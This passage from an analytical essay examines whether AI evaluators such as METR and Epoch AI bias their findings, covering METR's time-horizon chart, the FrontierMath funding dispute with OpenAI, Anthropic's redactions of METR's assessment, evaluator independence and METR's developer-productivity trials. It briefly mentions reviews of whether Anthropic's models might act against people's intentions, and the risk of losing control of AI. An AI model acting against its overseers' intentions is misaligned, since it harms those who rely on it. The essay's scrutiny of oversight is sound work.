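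Evidence about how METR made its choices is more useful. The researchers who wrote the tasks of under a minute did so without running any models on them, and then removed 5 of the 71 because more than one baseliner had failed them. That kept them from choosing tasks that produced a convenient trend, at least in this part of the suite. Much of Witkin's evidence, including the gap between contractors and maintainers, also comes from METR's own publications, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate concealment. It fits better with a milder charge, that METR put its findings about speed in the headline and some of its most awkward findings in the appendices. METR did not comment on Witkin's arguments before Transformer published them.

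The HCAST contributor similarly alleged directional bias but not an improper motive. The contributor saw no sign of p-hacking, or fishing for a desired result, and thought the researchers sincerely wanted the right answer, but found that the biases "consistently push conclusions in the scarier direction". "Consistently" is too strong, because the contributor also noted that leaving out failed attempts makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are. That by itself would make progress look slower, as would the instruction time on short tasks.

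### Marcus on the scale and the publicity

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had raised a more basic objection in 2025. They thought the vertical axis of METR's chart made little sense. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends on its length, and the time needed to answer a question depends on the question. One could put together a reasonable set of these tasks on which GPT-4 reached 50% at 30 seconds, and another on which it reached 50% at 20 minutes. They also asked where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

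Their two imaginary sets differ by a factor of 40. At one doubling every seven months, that moves the date of any milestone by about three years. METR found differences this large between real sets of tasks, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a computer's visual interface than for software tasks. Kwa also cites OpenAI's finding that, in a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no correlation with a model's success, even though price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

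An arbitrary scale can still show how fast something is growing if its steps stay the same size, so Marcus and Davis's conclusion that nobody can use the chart to make predictions doesn't quite follow. But the steps on METR's scale may differ in size. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Several leading models of 2023 and 2024 were in the easy stretch, so their progress may have looked faster than it was.

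On publicity, Marcus and Davis are more persuasive. They praised METR's tasks and most of its technical paper, but said its blog and tweets had dropped the paper's qualifications and made claims that went far beyond the study. The launch post, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), included a serious caveat about "the possibility of substantial model error", but illustrated it with the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which would bring AI that can do month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. METR could equally have warned there that progress on tasks a program can score might not carry over to other work. A reader who saw only the example it chose would learn only that the danger might be nearer than METR had estimated.

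Witkin makes the same complaint about METR's summary of its work, which refers to "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and leaves out both the 50% success rate and the unusual kind of task. These omissions all made the result sound more impressive, though every summary leaves things out. The publicity is the best evidence for the suspicion that attention favours steep trends. METR's staff have since tried to correct the misreadings. Sydney Von Arx, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said in an interview quoted by Derek Thompson that people were "reading too much into the graph".

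### Who uses the chart

The chart became famous. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* called it a Rorschach test in *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), an article that Malaysia's *Star* reprinted. Optimists cited it as a sign that general AI was near, people worried about AI safety cited it as a sign of catastrophe, and company executives changed their strategies because of it. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Roose that this was the first year in which it felt as though AI research might be automated within the year.

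Investors used METR's trend too. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published an essay, *2026: This is AGI*, which named the performance of AI agents as the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cited METR. It extended the seven-month doubling time to predict that agents would do a full day of expert work "reliably" by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. These dates roughly fit a starting point of 30 minutes, which is how long Sequoia thought agents could already work reliably. That is far below METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, so Sequoia made some allowance for reliability. But it stated no success rate, and it extended a trend based on six years of data for another eleven.

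The chart's design helped it attract attention. Kwa and colleagues wanted an intuitive measure, and hours of human work are easier to grasp than a test score. The logarithmic scale also gave readers a straight line that they could extend with a ruler. But neither the unit nor the scale makes the growth any faster.

In the nine months after METR published the paper, horizons grew about sixfold, whereas a doubling time of seven months implies growth of about 2.4 times. This fast growth kept the chart in the news, as each strong new model gave people another reason to share it. Marcus and Davis thought it spread because people "are repeating things that they want to believe". *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* also blames the readers, arguing that the plot "doesn't say what people want it to say". The chart could have spread for all of these reasons without METR slanting its work.

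METR is also known for a result that makes AI look less useful. In an experiment with software developers, those who used AI tools took 19% longer to do their work, although they had expected to be 24% faster. The mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown counts METR's research among the "now-famous studies" that people in AI recognize, and its page on METR features this experiment alongside the time horizon. So METR can get attention for bad news about AI's usefulness, as long as the news is surprising. A chart that showed horizons rising at an unremarkable rate would be a harder test, but METR has never had one to publish.

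### The effective-altruism charge

The attention has also brought political attacks. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had singled out some outside evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see AI as a threat to human survival. The critics also objected to the evaluators' ties to AI companies. These charges mattered because the AI industry and the White House were then working out who should check AI systems.

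Curi's article describes people's connections and the movement they belong to, but doesn't mention any error in METR's trend. METR openly states that it wants to help the world avoid catastrophe, so although belonging to a movement that fears AI could give someone a reason to prefer alarming results, that membership tells us little more about METR's motives. To show that the trend is biased, a critic would still have to find the decision that made it too steep. The attacks may also change METR's incentives, since an evaluator with political opponents has more to lose from an exaggerated result.

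### When a trend becomes a target

Another critic accepts the measurements but worries about their consequences. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who also wrote a task for METR, compares the time horizon to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, called the law "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 2000. Companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they invested enough to keep up. The essay argues that METR's trend likewise both predicts progress and causes it.

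Forecasts influence AI development through money and competition. If investors believe that time horizons will double every seven months, they fund companies to build systems that fit the forecast. The essay cites Sequoia, and an *Atlantic* article that used the time horizon as evidence against an AI bubble. The essay's author admits that this is not a complete or unbiased list of the coverage. The author also believes that AI companies are deliberately trying to score higher on METR's chart, though the argument doesn't depend on this.

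If the chart speeds up investment, progress really is faster, and METR would not be biased in reporting it. But if a company trained its models on tasks like METR's, horizons would rise faster than ability at other kinds of work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's private tasks are public, so companies could do this without seeing the tasks themselves. The trend would then be too steep even if METR had made every decision impartially.

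There are two reasons to doubt the effect has been large. METR published the trend in March 2025, so the chart can't have caused the six years of growth it first described. Moore's law also gave chip makers and their suppliers a specific target for the next generation of chips, whereas AI companies can't work out what to build from a longer time horizon. The faster growth after publication fits both the essay's argument and the acceleration that METR had already suspected in 2024.

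The essay also complicates the suspicion that METR's mission favours steep trends. Its author thinks the chart has helped AI companies and investors more than the public and has probably increased the risk from AI, and is "less proud" of having contributed to it. The author is mainly unsure about governments, which may have learned something useful from the chart. A group that accepted this argument and wanted to prevent a catastrophe would have a reason to make its trend less striking or stop publishing it. The mission favours a steep trend only if METR believes that alarming people makes them more careful, but Sequoia's readers were being told to place a bet rather than to take care.

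## The case that ties to AI companies compromise the measurers

Epoch and METR rely on the AI companies whose models they measure, which adds to the pressures of mission and publicity they would face without any industry ties. OpenAI has paid Epoch to produce test problems, and several companies give METR free use of their models and, at times, confidential information. A company that provides such support could influence what a group measures or publishes without asking for a particular result.

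### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

The best-documented case concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, the core of the benchmark, and owns them. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

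More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email their problems or write them in online editors, in case the problems leaked. But OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was funding the work, and it hadn't named the company. The contractor who later drew attention to the arrangement thought most contributors had expected that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

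The contract also barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement, but OpenAI granted it only ahead of the launch of its o3 model on 20 December. That day a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support, which the first four versions had not mentioned. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) contrasted this with the scores of under 2% that Epoch reported for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Readers could now find out that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not that it owned the problems and had access to the answers.

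That came out in January 2025, after the contractor complained on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors, and that they deserved to know who might see their work. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. When a reader urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, one of the contributing mathematicians replied that this would be little comfort, because it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it.

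Epoch then promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It kept working for OpenAI, which had already commissioned another set of even harder problems. When readers asked about a benchmark Epoch was developing to test how well AI uses a computer, an Epoch employee said their best guess was that it would stay private and under Epoch's control, but declined to commit to that.

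### What access could have done to o3's score

Gary Marcus told *Fortune* that OpenAI had staged the result to look closer to human-level AI than it was. He wanted to know whether the company had trained on the problems directly or used them to generate similar training material. Training directly on the solutions could have inflated the score enormously, since a model can memorise answers. No evidence of such training emerged in the dispute. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

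OpenAI could also have gained from the problems without training on them. A company that holds a test can run many experimental versions of a model on it and keep whichever does best. Suppose it tries eight equally able versions on 250 problems, and each can really solve 21%. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{250}} \approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 percentage points. As in the earlier example of eight analyses, the best of eight independent results averages 1.42 standard deviations above the truth, which here is nearly 25%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the real inflation would be smaller. Many rounds of this could add more, though part of the gain would then be real improvement at mathematics. One round could have added a few points to o3's score, but it could not have turned 2% into 25%.

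Epoch's safeguard was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If these were as hard as the rest and o3's 25% score was genuine, o3 should solve about 12 or 13 of them, with a result usually between 7 and 18. A model with a true success rate of 2% would solve about one. The set could therefore reveal wholesale memorisation, but it is too small to detect a score inflated by a few percentage points.

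But the safeguard came late. Besiroglu's apology described the held-back set as if it already existed, though Epoch AI clarified that it was still finalizing the set. So in December the public had a score that OpenAI had measured itself, on problems it owned, with no independent check. A lower score in a later test by Epoch would not have proved that OpenAI cheated, because the company might have given o3 more computing time or better tools, or tested a different version of the model.

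The episode is good evidence of a disclosure problem, because Epoch signed a contract that kept important facts from its contributors, and from readers while they were judging o3. It's much weaker evidence against the benchmark, since nothing in the dispute suggested that the problems were easy or faulty, or that Epoch had written them to suit OpenAI's models. But OpenAI could measure its progress on the problems whenever it liked, and its rivals could not. That advantage makes comparisons between companies less fair even if every score is honestly obtained.

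A sponsor could also affect how steep a trend looks by paying for harder or easier problems. A new model has the most room for a dramatic jump when existing models solve almost nothing, so OpenAI had a reason to want hard problems. Epoch also had a good reason to want them, because models soon outgrow easier tests. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, which limits the damage from one inflated score. This would help less if companies had paid for many of the benchmarks or seen their answers.

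### METR's donors and free tokens

METR has tried to stay out of this position by relying on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Security Institute (a British government body) and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. But AI companies give METR "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering.

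Free tokens create less dependence than cash would. METR can't pay salaries with them, and if a company stopped providing them, METR could still use its donations to pay for access to released models. The tokens save METR money, though it doesn't say how much. The saving will probably grow as AI agents take on more engineering, because METR will then use free tokens for work it would otherwise have to hire people to do. The companies' contribution could become large without METR changing its funding rules.

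METR has tightened its rules on donations from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, earlier said that METR was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and stayed below half of its funding. Under those limits, METR could in principle have received almost half its money from people whose salaries and shares depended on the companies it was testing. It now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. The rule's wording for donors doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares.

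Refusing the companies' money makes METR more dependent on its donors. METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as part of how the group keeps its research accurate. It also lists some of METR's achievements, starting with the seven-month doubling time, and describes this research as now central to forecasts of AI's impact. So METR uses its headline trend to raise money. But the list also includes METR's experiment with software developers, in which people overestimated how much AI helped them, so METR evidently doesn't think donors will pay only for signs of rapid progress. We can't tell from either entry whether a slower trend would have raised less money.

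### Assessing Anthropic on Anthropic's terms

Even a group funded by donations needs a company's consent to see its confidential data. METR needed Anthropic's consent to study how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, and published its assessment in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

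METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR had kept the right to tell readers when Anthropic did so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

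Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence. The company could refuse individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so the cancellation doesn't look like a reaction to a bad result. But it left outsiders without that information, which matters for judging the company.

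Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive. The concern about speed is credible, and METR has its own reason not to publish a guide to faster research, since it worries about AI developing too fast to control. But the redactions also hide the method from critics, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

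Bot Mutiny also reports METR's disclosure that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. The reviewer could have caught a doubtful calculation, but was less likely to notice a question that nobody asked in an interview. The disclosure still compares well with FrontierMath's, because METR's readers learned about the connection at the same time as the result.

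The terms were also better than those METR had accepted for some earlier work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to do serious harm by acting against people's intentions. They disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording and details of method while it was checking the text, but none of their conclusions. Even if all of this is true, readers can't tell whether such a veto influences what METR publishes, because a vetoed review would never have appeared.

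### Shared donors and shared staff

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the problem extends beyond the terms of any one assessment. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) responds to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and has published minimum conditions for outside evaluations. In the letter, the forum described how evaluators should work inside AI companies, somewhat as American regulators station inspectors at nuclear plants, and called for companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman asked whether the forum's own members met that description, and mapped their connections to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism.

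Bak-Coleman repeatedly found the same pattern, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all of these organisations. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute before becoming head of the evaluator Guidelight. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce.

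Bak-Coleman quotes a test for such connections from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff should write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole network and suggests imagining the same network in the oil industry. Few people would consider an evaluator of BP and Shell independent if a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded it, even though the charity stood between the companies and the evaluator.

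The comparison works as an argument about public trust, but it doesn't identify any measurement that these ties changed. Bak-Coleman expects readers to reply that people have sold their shares or changed their minds, and answers that the structure matters more than intentions. That is reasonable if the question is whether the public will accept these groups as overseers, but it leaves open which way the ties would skew a trend, since a former OpenAI employee may still feel loyal to the company or may have left over a disagreement with it.

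Shared donors do have one consequence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, which is that agreement between evaluators becomes weaker evidence. Suppose *n* groups each measure something with a typical error of *σ*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ* because they hire similar people and hold similar assumptions. The typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

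If each group's estimate has a typical error of *σ*, averaging the estimates of twelve independent groups would reduce the error to about 0.29*σ*. With a correlation of 0.75 between the groups' errors, it would fall only to 0.88*σ*, so twelve groups would be barely more reliable than one. The 0.75 is an invented figure, because nobody has measured the real correlation. But if METR, Epoch and the AI Futures Project share donors, staff and beliefs, their agreement that progress is fast is weaker evidence than the same agreement among unconnected groups.

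### Which way the ties would push

An AI company wants customers and investors to think its models are highly capable, and regulators and the public to think they are safe. A long time horizon helps the models look capable but may make them look less safe. An evaluator that wanted to please the company would therefore not know, from that wish alone, whether to overstate or understate the horizon.

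The companies' help could unintentionally make the trend steeper. A model scores better when people who know it well set up its tools and instructions, and METR's effort on this was already uneven in 2025. If companies now give METR more help with new models than they gave with old ones, the new models will score closer to their full ability, and the trend will rise too fast even if every recent measurement is correct.

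METR's record gives little support to the idea that it offers reassurance about risk in return for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to a survey of how staff used the company's models, citing the sample size, the wording and its own earlier research on how badly people judge such things. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

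As Brinsa describes, METR also revealed that the private version of the August report was less certain than the public one about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. An evaluator that wanted only to stay on good terms with the company would have had little reason to point this out. METR has also agreed with several of Anthropic's broader conclusions about risk, but this is weak evidence of bias, since the conclusions may be right.

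The evidence that company ties lead to silence is much stronger. OpenAI's contract kept Epoch from naming its sponsor, and Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, had also signed an agreement not to disparage the company. Barnes assumed that it didn't cover factual criticism and said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected any decision. But Barnes thought the agreement had probably had some effect, mostly because Barnes wanted to be known for keeping agreements and to be trusted by companies with confidential information.

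Keeping AI companies' goodwill is part of METR's work. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. The policy covers METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as the models it sees. Only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. Goodwill also matters for METR's influence. METR (2025) planned for each of its three main lines of research to directly inform how companies manage risk, which can happen only if the companies listen.

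METR itself notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Suppose an evaluator expects to do ten more assessments at a company, and harsh criticism would raise the chance of exclusion from all ten by 10 percentage points. On average, the evaluator would lose one assessment by criticising. Even if the company made no threat, the evaluator might reasonably decide that a minor complaint isn't worth that loss, and decide the same about the next one.

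Withholding information can make progress look faster or slower, depending on what is missing, but it mainly prevents outsiders from finding errors in either direction. Company ties are a more serious problem for METR's assessments of what happens inside AI companies than for its time-horizon chart. The chart relies on METR's own tasks and mostly covers models that anyone can pay to use, and METR has published enough about it for critics such as Witkin to find many of its weaknesses. Company ties could become a bigger problem for the chart if its trend comes to depend more on unreleased models.

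### Why measurers stay close to the companies

Evaluators reply, with good reason, that they can't do this work without contact with the companies. Barnes has said that companies' willingness to share access and information limits outside evaluation more than METR's capacity or expertise does. Only Anthropic had its unreleased models' scores and the dates its staff began using them. Someone who refused all contact with the company could not have discovered that its private report differed from its public one.

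Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar argument from the company's side. Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and their reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company. METR meets the financial condition better than some other evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

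Some in the field disagree that evaluators should refuse payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in larger and older industries. Unpaid evaluation leaves the cost to donors, so only groups with generous donors can afford it. This could worsen the problem Bak-Coleman complains about, that evaluators are too alike.

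The need for expertise also explains much of the movement of staff. METR hires people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies and has to compete with what those companies pay, so job offers will go in both directions. If METR excluded everyone who had ever discussed a job with an AI company, it would probably lose many of the people best able to tell when a company's argument is wrong. It could more easily keep them off assessments of the company they had talked to, but because the team is small and the subject specialised, even this would leave less expertise for those assessments.

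But evaluators who need access don't necessarily need every condition that comes with it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis of evidence that the company has redacted. The assessment probably could not have happened without some of that secrecy. Epoch had a weaker excuse for hiding its sponsor's name. It needed money and mathematicians to write the FrontierMath problems, but the secrecy did not improve the problems, and Besiroglu later said that telling the contributors should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal.

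## The case that these groups are rewarded for accuracy

The FrontierMath dispute ended with Epoch apologising publicly. It had good reason to, because a group that measures AI progress depends on people believing its numbers, including people who don't share its views. Readers who already expect fast progress hardly need METR's measurements to convince them. The measurements can change the minds of sceptical officials, economists and engineers, but these sceptics would be the first to stop listening if someone caught METR exaggerating.

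METR describes similar aims in a post about how it communicates its research. It writes that it tries to convince itself and "an intelligent, informed and sceptical audience", and that it gives up opportunities for influence when they would reduce accuracy. Any research group would say this, so METR's conduct is better evidence. For its best-known trial, it took comments on the design and drafts from Ernest Davis, who with Gary Marcus had criticised the time-horizon chart, and from forecasters such as Cotra and Lifland.

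### A trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which AI tools slowed software developers down. The trial recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

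Defining the jobs in advance settled what counted as finished work. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can increase both without more work getting done. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports later research in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code without a matching increase in released software.

Becker and colleagues estimated the change in completion time,

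$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

and over 246 jobs it came to +19%. A job that took two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. The developers, who had expected a 24% saving, still believed after the trial that AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off. The average prediction was a saving of 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine-learning experts, although METR paid them more for better guesses.

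The team used a regression to estimate that jobs took 19% longer with AI. A simple comparison of averages would have given a more dramatic figure of 34%, but it would not have allowed for the developers' predictions, made before the coin flip, that the jobs later done with AI would be slightly harder.

Because the result surprised them, the researchers looked into 21 possible explanations and labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the developers had spent their time. They found evidence for five, including the developers' close knowledge of their own projects and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions they accepted less than 44% of the time. They found evidence against six, including cheating and the use of outdated models, and couldn't settle the other ten. The slowdown held up under these checks, and METR published it.

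### The title of the chart

The paper's title is neutral, but METR expected many people to see only the main chart and thought hard about the chart's heading. One option was "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence for this was stronger than the evidence for a slowdown, because the 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The low end was close to zero, but even that was far from the time savings the developers believed in. METR also thought the overestimate was more likely than the slowdown to hold for other kinds of work and for later models.

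This option would also have suited METR's outlook. According to the post, many METR researchers believe AI is advancing quickly and worry that humanity is unprepared. They feared that readers would take a slowdown to mean that AI tools were useless, but reasoned that if they were overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would mislead people. They had measured a real effect that was somewhat in tension with their own time-horizon trend, so they thought it particularly important to report it clearly. They started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added details about the developers and projects.

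METR's mission favoured a title about people misjudging their own speed, but METR chose one about AI slowing programmers down. That is good evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, in which a group that fears fast progress plays down whatever makes AI look weak. It is no evidence that METR wasn't seeking attention, because the title it chose also attracts more of it. The account is also METR's own, written after the decision, though few organisations volunteer that they considered a framing that fitted their beliefs better.

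In the same post, METR said many people had taken its time-horizon paper to be about all tasks, when METR was comfortable making claims only about software tasks that a program can score. The team wished it had made this clearer in places such as the launch post. Marcus and Davis had made a similar complaint. METR put its warnings on the chart that made AI look weak, but had left some of them out of the publicity for the trend that made AI look strong. Learning from experience would explain the difference, since the trend was published first.

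### Findings that weaken the groups' own metrics

METR also examined whether automatic scoring, which its time horizon relies on, overstates how much usable work AI does. Its own staff first reviewed one model's code on 18 tasks. METR (2026) then did a larger review with SWE-bench Verified, using model runs that Epoch had collected. It hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

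The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' scores by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness. A model whose work they approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. METR pointed out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most programmers, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems.

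METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones (standard error 5.5), which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in one of the three projects the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones. METR called this weak evidence that usable work was improving more slowly, which seems right. It advised forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

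Epoch has published a similar finding about its index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and neither did the other four. Epoch has also been careful with encouraging results. It studied the engineers who work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and estimated how much effort each day's output represented. The share of days with output representing at least 24 hours of effort rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch wrote that this suggested AI was helping but was not causal evidence, because it couldn't compare the engineers with others who worked without AI.

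Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the time-horizon paper, warned against reading too much into it in a January 2026 note for METR. Kwa had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can hand over four-hour tasks, since some work isn't worth automating below 98% reliability. To measure horizons at 99% reliability, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, but its whole 2025 suite had only 170. Kwa also warned that the AI Futures Project's forecast depended heavily on how much each doubling of the horizon speeds up the next. There is little data on that setting, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

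Nearly all of these corrections make the chart less exciting. But while Kwa gave up claims about precision and breadth, he stood by the slope, a doubling every six to seven months, and the forecast of month-long tasks around 2030. The paper's reputation rests mostly on those two numbers, so the note did the team less harm than it might seem. Kwa also admitted that tasks and baselines were so expensive that the team did the least work it could to get a "sufficiently robust result".

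### A speed-up that METR declined to announce

METR measured the slowdown with the AI tools of early 2025, and began a second trial that August. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. Among the returning developers, AI cut the time a task took by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Among the new ones, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

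METR could have announced that AI had gone from slowing programmers down to speeding them up. Instead, its researchers gave their update the dull title *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) and called the data unreliable. Other people did announce a speedup, and *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost.

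The trial had run into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others did something else while AI agents worked on a task, which made it hard to measure how long either had taken. METR (2026) concluded that its estimates were probably too low and that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier. It based this partly on conversations with participants, even though the first trial had found that developers judge their own speed badly.

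The episode is therefore mixed evidence. METR refused a headline that would have suited its mission, but it also told readers that the truth was probably more impressive than the data. It had good reasons to say so. The possibility that people who rely heavily on AI might not take part had also come up in the first trial, where it was unclear whether this mattered.

METR has since tried a design that gives people no reason to avoid taking part. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had AI, the pilot doesn't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it. It also covers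 a single task that METR chose, so it loses some of the realism that made the 2025 trial convincing.

### What open data can catch

METR published the data from both trials, so outsiders can check whether its analyses are biased. A blogger writing as TFD (2026) used the second trial's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and estimated a 6% speed-up over the whole sample and 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. The second figure fits METR's explanation, because if AI helps most where developers expect it to, leaving out those tasks hides part of the benefit. Outside analyses need checking too, since TFD had to correct a mathematical slip after posting.

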